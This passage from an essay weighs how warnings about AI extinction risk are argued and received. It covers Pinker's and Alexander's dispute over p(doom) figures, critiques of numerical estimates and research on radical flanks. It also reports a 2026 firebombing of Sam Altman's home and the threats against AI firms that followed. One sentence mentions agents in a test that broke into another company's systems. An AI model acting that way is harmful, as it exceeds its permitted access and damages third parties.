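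Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November with ridicule of his own in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He noted that Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, higher than the betting odds on Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He also mocked *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, because its authors had called 2027 the most likely year and 2027 was six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030, and he concedes that the authors' median dates were later than 2027. Readers who remember only the title will probably conclude in January 2028 that the forecast failed.

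Pinker and Alexander each spent much of their effort on the other's record. That is fair up to a point, since listeners use track records to tell careful sources from careless ones, but it hid how much the two agree on. Pinker wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow development. Someone could support all of these measures, and the two men disagree mainly about the slowdown.

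### Whether to quote the odds

Two writers for Breakthrough Journal would rather people stopped talking about "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent years disputing predictions of environmental apocalypse. They say an exact-looking number can hide weak assumptions, so analysts should trace how a disaster could happen.

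They also think extinction is the wrong threshold. Their example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads. Such a war could still kill billions, and a debate that sets it aside because it wouldn't cause extinction is flawed. They add that talk of doom distracts from ways people might misuse AI.

Their reassurance about accidents is less convincing. They say every high-profile incident involved models in training or in tests designed to push them to their limits. That is true of the Hugging Face attack, but the agents still broke into another company's systems, so a test can do harm outside the laboratory.

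*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* similarly criticizes presenting speculation as numbers, but grants that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available but argues that policymakers can also use other tools for handling uncertainty.

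Numerical estimates can help show where people disagree. A participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risk found arguments over a precisely defined p(doom) frustrating, but the arguments revealed that people mainly disagreed about whether AI would transform the world this century.

Speakers can also protect themselves against the charge of crying wolf by giving an honest probability. Suppose a listener can't decide between Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at about 10%, and a sceptic who puts it at zero. If the decade passes safely, the listener's confidence in Hubinger should fall only from 50% to 47%, because he thought survival was 90% likely. Had he put the chance of extinction at 99%, it should fall to 1%. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* adds that such certainty gives a busy audience an easy excuse to dismiss the speaker as crazy, even if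 the estimate follows from his assumptions. So it is safest for a speaker who warns early to admit that the warning will probably turn out wrong. But that admission makes a poor headline, and few listeners will calculate how much their confidence should change.

### Violence and the radical flank

Some people who fear AI want to take stronger action than writing letters. Sociologists call the most militant part of a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it helps or hurts the moderates.

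Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, and those who also read about a radical group in the same movement supported the moderate group more. This happened when the radical group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when only its demands were radical. The contrast made the moderates seem less extreme, although the description of them was the same.

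In earlier experiments, though, Willer and Feinberg found that extreme protests made people less willing to support the movement that carried them out. Both results can be true if a firebombing reduces support for the group behind it but makes a moderate group's petition look reasonable. Moderates benefit only if the public can tell the factions apart, which is easier in an experiment than after a real attack.

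Early on 10 April 2026, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had recently written that AI would "lead to human extinction", according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Ellis, Elinson and Li reported in The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) that officers found a manifesto in favour of killing AI executives and investors. His mental health was also discussed at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

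Ellis and colleagues describe a wider rise in threats against AI companies. Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. Some of the threats have motives other than fear of extinction. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children over something he accused the company of stealing.

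Campaign groups condemned the attack quickly. Stop AI, which wants companies to stop developing frontier AI, said it did not "condone any violence whatsoever", according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*. PauseAI had a harder time because the suspect had used its public chat server. The group said he had joined about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and played no other part, and that a moderator had warned him about one of the messages. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes him as writing there that it was "time to actually act". The article first called him a likely follower of PauseAI, then added the group's denial in an update. Moderate groups can't gain much from the contrast between themselves and an attacker if readers think he was one of them.

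Critics also blamed the warnings. In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky argued that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a ban on advanced AI. The engineer John Alioto called this violent rhetoric that had helped to bring about the attack. Liron Shapira, a podcaster and PauseAI member who debated him in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, answered that any strictly enforced treaty relies on force as a last resort, and that this has nothing to do with lawless attacks. Shapira is right about what the article proposed, but plenty of people will have heard about the airstrikes and not the treaty. This is the kind of misunderstanding that the quality-first side worries about.

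Altman also blamed words, but the ones he mentioned were in an "incendiary article" about him. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*, he wrote in a post that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" and asked people to tone things down. In the same post, he said fear of AI was justified.

The attack evidently didn't discredit the cause for long, since 48% of Americans favoured a pause five months later. Nobody can say whether the figure would have been higher or lower without the attack. One attack is also too little to show that extinction warnings lead to violence, when many millions of people have heard them and stayed peaceful. PauseAI argued that it is more dangerous to leave frightened people without peaceful ways to act, because some of them may then act alone. If that is right, the riskiest message tells people they are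 all about to die and gives them nothing to do about it.
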